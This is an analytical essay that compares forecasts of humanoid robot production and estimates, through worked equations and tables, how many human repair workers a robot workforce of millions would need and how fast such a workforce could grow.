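If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusual luck. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China at best, and more than two years in most Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 very large factories and 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

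Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. If manufacturers made two million humanoids in 2030 and doubled their output every year, they would have made more than 100 million by the end of 2035, eight years after the surge in demand. Manufacturers could therefore reach 100 million slightly sooner than Lee expects, but only if a capable design existed by 2027 and demand kept growing.

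The Epoch AI forecast counts robots as they leave the factory and includes no lifespan or repair rate. Repairs would use parts that are also needed to build new robots. If each robot in a fleet of 10 million humanoids needed one new planetary reducer a year, repairs would use enough reducers to build about 1.7 million new humanoids.

Other forecasts cover prices and sales more than useful work. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, 112 forecasters put a 74% chance on a general-purpose robot that learns from video selling for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% in an earlier snapshot (Metaculus, *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Nineteen forecasters expected that a commercially available robot would be able to build a personal computer alone by August 2030 (Metaculus, *When will commercially available robots be able to build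 a personal computer*). Another 23 predicted that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for housework before 2031 (Metaculus, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, 2024).

Building one computer is a useful test of a robot's hands and planning, but it would not show whether its fingers would last long enough to build a thousand. Durability also affects cost, since a $20,000 robot that lasted one year would cost more per year than a $60,000 robot that lasted five.

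Sales of ordinary industrial robots have grown much more slowly. Deloitte says they have been flat at about 500,000 a year since 2021 and could reach a million by 2030. These machines already have buyers and repair networks, so their slow growth suggests that reliability alone does not create demand, since sellers soon run out of customers for a robot that can do only a few jobs.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes much faster change, though as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with that delay, only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). This figure measures employment, so it does not show whether the economy could manage without the remaining workers.

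### Whether organisations set the pace

All of these forecasts could predict change too early if companies and governments are slow to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials unless institutions find a safe way to shorten them.

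In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that makers of products such as driverless cars can learn from failures only once the products are used in real conditions. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption lags behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

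Cotra expects much shorter delays within the AI industry. AI companies already try to automate their own work and do not face the rules that govern many consumer products. She therefore doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years once the technology worked.

Mining has examples of both slow and fast automation. Rio Tinto's driverless trains started about four years late, partly because the company had to convert a working railway. China's fleet of driverless mining trucks, however, almost quadrupled in one year. Organisations can move quickly when a machine already works and its owner controls the site. An economy without human labour would also have to automate places with many owners, old equipment and little money to replace it.

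### What the forecasts assume about repair

Kapoor and colleagues do not forecast a date or discuss robot repair. The dated forecasts and the estimates of growth treat it very differently:

| Forecast | What it predicts | Reliability and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI more likely than not within 10 years | Robots maintain one another; no breakdown rate |
| Lee | Less than 10% within 20 years; median of 50 years | Repair is a central obstacle; no breakdown rate |
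| Forethought | Robots double in about a year, or a few years, once they need no human labour | No robot lifespan or repair time |
| Denain and Rivière | 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 74% chance of a general-purpose robot under $20,000 before 2030 | None stated |
| Deloitte | Industrial robot sales may reach a million a year by 2030 | None stated |
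| 80,000 Hours, on *AI 2040* | 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s | None given with the figure |

Lee gives repair the most weight, but even he does not say how reliable a robot would have to be to change his mind. He would watch how many humanoids there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily people can repair them. A rapid rise in their number would count against his forecast even if the robots were not very good. Shipments have risen rapidly in 2026, but this would be stronger evidence against his forecast if most buyers were using the robots to replace workers.

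Lee and Cotra would also interpret some evidence differently. If companies automated most work with specialised machines and hired people to load and repair them, Cotra would see progress towards self-sufficiency, while Lee would see a sign that people were still essential, because each improvement in the machines would still leave people work to do beside them. He considers humanoids the better indicator because they could take over that work too.

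State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* suggests more specific evidence to track. Its forecasters misjudged investment in humanoids, which reached roughly $3 billion in 2025. They now want to know whether customers renew their contracts, how much they use the robots, how often people have to intervene and how much maintenance the robots need. Investment and shipments can rise for years before these measures improve.

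## How many people a large robot workforce would need for repairs

The field records are good enough to estimate how many people would have to repair a large robot workforce. The number at work on an average day is:

repair workers = robots × operating hours per day × maintenance ratio × share of repair hours that robots cannot do ÷ length of a human shift

The maintenance ratio is calculated as if people did all the repairs and servicing. In an example where every input is assumed, 100 million robots work 20 hours a day, every 100 robot-hours require one hour of repair, and people work 8-hour shifts. The robots would run for 2 billion hours a day and need 20 million hours of repair, which would take 2.5 million people. If robots did 90% of the repairs, 250,000 people would still have to work each day. Because people take days off, keeping 250,000 at work every day would take about 365,000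 employees working 2,000 hours a year each.

The 90% has to be a share of repair hours rather than of repairs, because the repairs left to people would probably be the hardest. If robots did nine repairs in ten but the tenth took five times as long as each of the others, people would work 36% of the hours, and almost 900,000 people would have to work each day.

### Which input matters most

A ratio of 0.01 is optimistic for today's robots. 快科技 (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, quotes a robot repairer in Hangzhou who says a skilled technician repairs about 30 robots a month, or about five and a half hours per robot in a 2,000-hour working year. At that pace, a ratio of 0.01 requires a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 560 hours, or four weeks of 20-hour days. The repair rate is one person's estimate, published on a platform for user uploads, and the 30 robots may include four-legged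 ones, which are easier to repair.

Agility's service budget for its humanoid, Digit, implied an MTBF of at least 130 hours, which gives a ratio of about 0.04 at the Hangzhou pace. For mine trucks and loaders, fxsuprapto (2008) puts the ratio at 0.25 to 0.30 at best, counting only on-site work, though it is also a weak source because it is a blog. These machines are far larger than a humanoid, so their ratio is better used as a high case than as a prediction.

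After a century of mass production, cars in the United States need roughly 0.015 mechanic-hours per hour of driving. This estimate assumes that Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour. It also uses the 2024 count of 805,600 car mechanics in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Service Technicians and Mechanics*.

| Maintenance ratio | Basis | People do all repairs | Robots do 90% | Robots do 99% |
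|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Assumed | 2.5 million | 250,000 | 25,000 |
| 0.015 | American cars | 3.8 million | 380,000 | 38,000 |
| 0.04 | Humanoid with an MTBF of 130 hours | 10 million | 1 million | 100,000 |
| 0.30 | Mine trucks and loaders | 75 million | 7.5 million | 750,000 |
| 1.25 | Hypothetical rescue robot with an MTBF of 8 hours | 313 million | 31 million | 3.1 million |

The last row is useful as a warning, but it doesn't describe a realistic workforce, because nobody would build 100 million robots that each needed more than an hour of repair per hour of work.

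Halving any input except shift length halves the number of people needed. The maintenance ratio matters most because it is so uncertain, varying thirtyfold in the evidence even without the rescue robot. Agility plans to run its robots for 11 hours a day over two shifts. Using that figure instead of 20 hours would reduce the number of people needed by 45%. Moving from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts would reduce it by a third.

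The share of repairs that robots can do could matter even more. Raising it from 90% to 99% would cut the remaining human labour by a factor of ten, as would raising it from zero to 90%. There is no field evidence for choosing a value, because people did or directly controlled almost all the repairs in the six records, apart from restarts and changed commands.

### Thousands or tens of millions

These results cover most of the gap between the two sides in Cotra and Lee, where Cotra thinks a few thousand people could be enough and Lee expects tens of millions. With 100 million robots and a ratio of 0.01, robots would have to do 99.96% of the repairs to reduce the number of repair workers to 1,000 a day. Cotra describes only millions of robots, however, and with 5 million, they would have to do 99.2%. If 100 million robots had a ratio of 0.08 and people did all the repairs, repair alone would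 take 20 million people.

Both forecasters also count people who do other physical work, so the repair calculation gives only part of the total. An AI-run economy could still need many people even if robot repairs required few.

It also leaves out remote help. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, calculates that 100 robots would need 50 hours of operator time a day if each required one half-hour intervention daily. At that rate, 100 million robots would need more than 6 million operators working 8-hour shifts. If each intervention took five minutes, they would need about a million. Capable AI could take over much of this work because it doesn't require anyone on site.

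### When a robot workforce can grow

A robot workforce grows only if it builds new machines faster than old ones wear out. If robots do all the building and repair, the yearly growth rate is:

growth = (hours worked per robot × share left after repairs × share of that spent on building ÷ labour to build one robot) − (1 ÷ service life in years)

Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, uses an equation of the same form for industrial equipment in a space settlement. In his example of a settlement for 1,000 people, if 3,000 tonnes of equipment arrive each year, wear lengthens the time needed to assemble it from 9 years to about 13. At 1,000 tonnes a year, the settlement never reaches its target because equipment wears out as fast as it arrives.

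The labour needed to build a robot is hard to estimate. Epoch AI's staffing figures for humanoid factories imply only 8 to 24 hours per robot, but these exclude most of the work of making parts and materials. Forethought puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. For a $100,000 robot, that would be $50,000 of labour, or 2,000 hours at $25 an hour. The example below adds 3,000 hours for the robot's share of new factories, mines and power stations, for a total of 5,000.

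Suppose each robot works 7,300 hours a year (20 hours a day), spends 5% of them on repairs and lasts five years. The workforce spends 30% of its remaining time building robots and the infrastructure to make them, and the rest on other work, such as producing chips and electricity. Each robot then contributes 7,300 × 0.95 × 0.30 = 2,081 hours of building a year, enough for 0.42 of a new robot. One robot in five wears out each year, so the workforce grows by about 22% a year.

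| Change to the example | New robots per existing robot | Worn out | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.20 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| Repairs take 30% of working time | 0.31 | 0.20 | 11% | 7 years |
| Robots last 2.7 years | 0.42 | 0.37 | 5% | 14 years |
| Robots last 2 years | 0.42 | 0.50 | −8% | Never |
| Building takes 2,500 hours | 0.83 | 0.20 | 63% | 1.4 years |
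| Building takes 10,000 hours | 0.21 | 0.20 | 1% | More than 80 years |

When robots do the repairs, repair labour affects the growth of the robot workforce less than service life or build labour does. Spending six times as long on repairs makes the workforce take twice as long to double, but cutting the robots' life from five years to two makes it shrink. Repairs are a much greater obstacle if people have to do them, because the number of human repairers would have to double every three and a half years along with the robots, unless the machines became more reliable or took over more of the work.

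A five-year life at 20 hours a day is demanding, since the robot would have to work for 36,500 hours. Agility also assumes five years, but its robots would work two shifts, or only about 20,000 hours in total. At 20 hours a day, a robot would reach that total in 2.7 years. A car that lasts 200,000 miles at 30 miles an hour has run for less than 7,000 hours, so cars are encouraging evidence about repair labour but not about how long a constantly working machine would last.

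The labour needed to build each robot also depends on how fast the robot workforce grows. Forethought notes that if the number of robots doubled every year, a factory would have to recover its cost in one year instead of the usual ten, which would raise that part of the cost tenfold. A fast-growing workforce could therefore need well over 5,000 hours of labour per robot, at least until factories became easier to build.

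### Robots that repair robots

The clearest examples of robots repairing other equipment come from space. In 2011 Dextre, a two-armed robot on the International Space Station, replaced a faulty circuit-breaker box, a job astronauts had previously done on spacewalks, according to the Canadian Space Agency (2011). The Canadian Space Agency (2014) then announced the first robotic self-repair in space, in which Dextre would replace two cameras on the robotic system it belongs to. Universe Today reported that ground controllers did the work over several days. Dextre did the manual work in place of astronauts, but people still directed it, and the station's designers had made many of the station's parts easy to exchange.

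Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, describes what a more independent repair system would require. Most of the work in his design is swapping computer modules. Mobile robots would carry parts to fixed arms, which would replace pumps and power equipment and could also repair the mobile robots. Every robot would have replaceable joints and cameras, and attachment points that another robot could use to tow it after a power failure.

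In this design, repairing the robots takes about 2% to 3.5% of all robot working time, based on Turyshev's assumptions about failures and repair times. The share could be much higher in a real system. Turyshev notes that no one had yet shown a robot repairing a disabled maintenance robot in orbit, or completing hundreds of repairs a year at the required reliability.

Having several repair robots helps less if the same fault can disable all of them. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, Turyshev considers two robots that can repair each other. If their failures are independent, cutting repair time from 48 hours to 6 makes it eight times rarer for both to be out of action at once. If there is also a modest risk of a shared cause, such as a software bug, the same cut makes it only 1.36 times rarer. A workforce of 100 million robots running the same software could have this problem on a far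 larger scale.

Meta is testing robots that swap cables and restart servers in its data centres. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* reports that they are slower than people and work under supervision, but that one Meta worker thought a successful cable-swapping system could remove up to 80% of the work in some roles. If robots did 80% of repairs in the 100-million-robot example, the rest would still require 500,000 people working each day. Data centres are also an easy place to start because they hold thousands of similar machines in neat rows.

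Slow repair work matters when the machines need a lot of it. If a robot takes three times as long as a person to make repairs, a maintenance ratio of 0.05 becomes 0.15, which leaves most of the workforce free for other work. A ratio of 0.30 becomes 0.90, so nine-tenths of robot labour would go into maintenance.

Researchers at Columbia University have tried a different design, in which robots grow and heal by taking parts from other robots or their surroundings (Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*). *Robot Metabolism* (2024), which describes the work, argues that open-ended growth and healing are possible only if robots are made from a few kinds of simple module. Building robots this way would make repair much easier to automate, but a humanoid's hand and forearm have many different parts in a small space.

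### Better diagnosis and design

AI could reduce repair labour before robots can do the repairs. It could compare sensor readings from millions of machines, identify the failing part and tell someone how to replace it. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) describes robots worn on or near the body that talk their users through repairs. The paper calls this "self-repairing", although a person does all the physical work.

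Such guidance would make repairers easier to train, but it would save only some of their time. In Hangzhou, a technician inspects the robot, uses software to look for the fault, replaces parts or mends wiring, and then tests the robot's movements. If diagnosis and testing took half of repairers' time and AI did both, the basic example would need 1.25 million people instead of 2.5 million. 快科技 lists burnt-out motors, broken joints and worn wiring as the most common humanoid faults, and all of these need new parts or manual work.

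Automated repair has long lagged behind automated diagnosis. In a 2017 manuscript, *Efficient task and path planning for maintenance automation using a robot system*, Friedrich, Csiszar and colleagues (2025) noted extensive research on diagnosing faults but found no general method for robots to plan and carry out different maintenance tasks. Robots are much more capable now, but Maintenance World (2026) concludes that a humanoid is "not a technician" and works well only when people have designed the task to suit it.

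Redesigning robots could save more labour than diagnosing their faults, because a redesign can remove the part that fails, as Figure did with the moving cables in its robot's forearm. AI could find such weaknesses quickly in the records of a large fleet. Engineers would still need time to test whether a new joint lasted for years, although they could shorten the tests by running many copies at once under heavier loads.

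### Reliability through mass production

Mass production gives engineers many more failures to learn from. A common way to estimate the benefit is the Duane model, which comes from a General Electric engineer's study of aircraft engines and other equipment in the 1960s. In this model, each tenfold increase in total operating hours multiplies the MTBF by a constant, often between two and three, as long as engineers keep fixing the causes of failure.

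Suppose Digit has an MTBF of 130 hours after its first 65,000 hours of work, and each tenfold increase in total hours multiplies the MTBF by 2.5. The MTBF would then reach 560 hours after about 2.5 million hours of work. 350 robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in a year, so the 0.01 ratio may be attainable long before there are 100 million robots. But Digit's real MTBF is unknown, and a new design could bring new faults. The model also describes the removal of design faults better than it describes ordinary wear.

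Better reliability does not necessarily reduce the number of repairers needed. On the same curve, doubling the hours worked raises the MTBF by about a third. If the number of robots doubled at the same time, the total amount of repair would still grow by half.

American cars show a similar effect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of mechanics to grow by 4% between 2024 and 2034. Athens Tech's *Automotive Technology*, quoting the bureau, explains that there will be more vehicles on the road and that owners are keeping them longer. Electric cars need less maintenance, which may limit demand, but advanced safety systems create new repair work. Cars still need human mechanics, but nobody has had to design them for repair by robots.

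### Disposable robots

A cheap robot may not be worth repairing. Ukraine's supply robots are already disposable in practice, since enemy fire destroys many of them after a few missions. Lee accepts that frequent breakdowns would matter little if an AI needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, because it could constantly repair or replace them.

Replacement makes automation much easier, because it moves work from scattered sites into a factory. Assembling new parts at a workstation may be much easier for a robot than removing a bent joint from a muddy machine. Replacement could therefore reduce the number of people needed even if it increased the total amount of robot labour.

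At a large scale, though, each robot has to last long enough to help build its replacement. In the growth example, a robot that worked for 560 hours before its first failure would contribute only 168 of the 5,000 hours needed to replace it. Without repairs, each robot would have to work for about 16,700 hours, or 2.3 years at 20 hours a day, to keep the number of robots steady. Robots could therefore be thrown away after their first failure only if they were very simple or very reliable.

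Replacing failed modules is a compromise between repairing individual parts and replacing whole machines. In an example from *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, eight of 100 half-tonne machines fail each year, and replacing them whole takes 4 tonnes of new equipment. If swapping a 100-kilogram module fixes 80% of the failures, the annual total falls to 1.74 tonnes, including supplies for the repair system. The saving would matter most where transport is expensive.

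Modules also let owners keep the parts that last. *Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports that some companies plan to discard whole orbital data centres when their chips become obsolete after three to five years. Turyshev's design would let them replace the chips and keep the solar panels and radiators. Similarly, a robot's owner could throw away a worn forearm and keep the legs.

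### Rebuilt sites, scattered sites and spare parts

An AI-run economy could also make repairs easier by rebuilding its worksites. Robots could bring broken machines to workshops with known layouts, standard tools and spare modules. In his paper on orbital data centres, Turyshev recommends automating work where the geometry is designed and repeatable, instead of expecting general AI to make up for hard-to-maintain equipment. He also prefers specialised machines to humanoids for most repairs.

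Workshops would help least with robots that could not reach them. A humanoid that collapsed in a narrow tunnel would need another machine to get past it, lift it and bring it out. Rebuilding would therefore probably become worthwhile sooner at a chip factory than along a rural power line.

Repair workers would also have to travel between scattered sites. If people did 10% of the repairs in the basic example and drove for two hours for every hour of repair, the number at work each day would rise from 250,000 to 750,000. *Japan's first robot ambulance works the 9-1-1 lines for humanoids* (Ghoshal, 2026) describes a van that already takes a human engineer to broken humanoids. A driverless van could free the engineer from driving, but the trip would still take time away from other repairs unless a robot could do the job instead.

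A large robot fleet leaves many jobs unfinished even when its success rate is very high. Turyshev estimates that an orbital data centre would need about 400 maintenance operations a year per megawatt of computing power. At one gigawatt, robots that completed 99% of these operations, including retries with another tool or robot, would leave 4,000 unfinished each year. A 99.99% success rate would still leave 40. If those 40 had nothing in common, people might be the only ones able to deal with them.

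Spare machines can keep the work going in the meantime. In another of Turyshev's examples, a data centre loses about 1% of its yearly capacity if it waits 180 days for replacement equipment, but less than 0.01% if it switches to a spare within a day. Owners could tolerate slow repairs if they could afford enough spare robots, but someone or something would still have to restock the spares.

A robot workforce needs a supply of every kind of part. Turyshev points out that surplus steel cannot replace a missing actuator or electronic component, so total output can grow while a shortage of one part stops repairs. Robots that could do every repair themselves would still depend on people if the factory making their joint bearings needed human workers.
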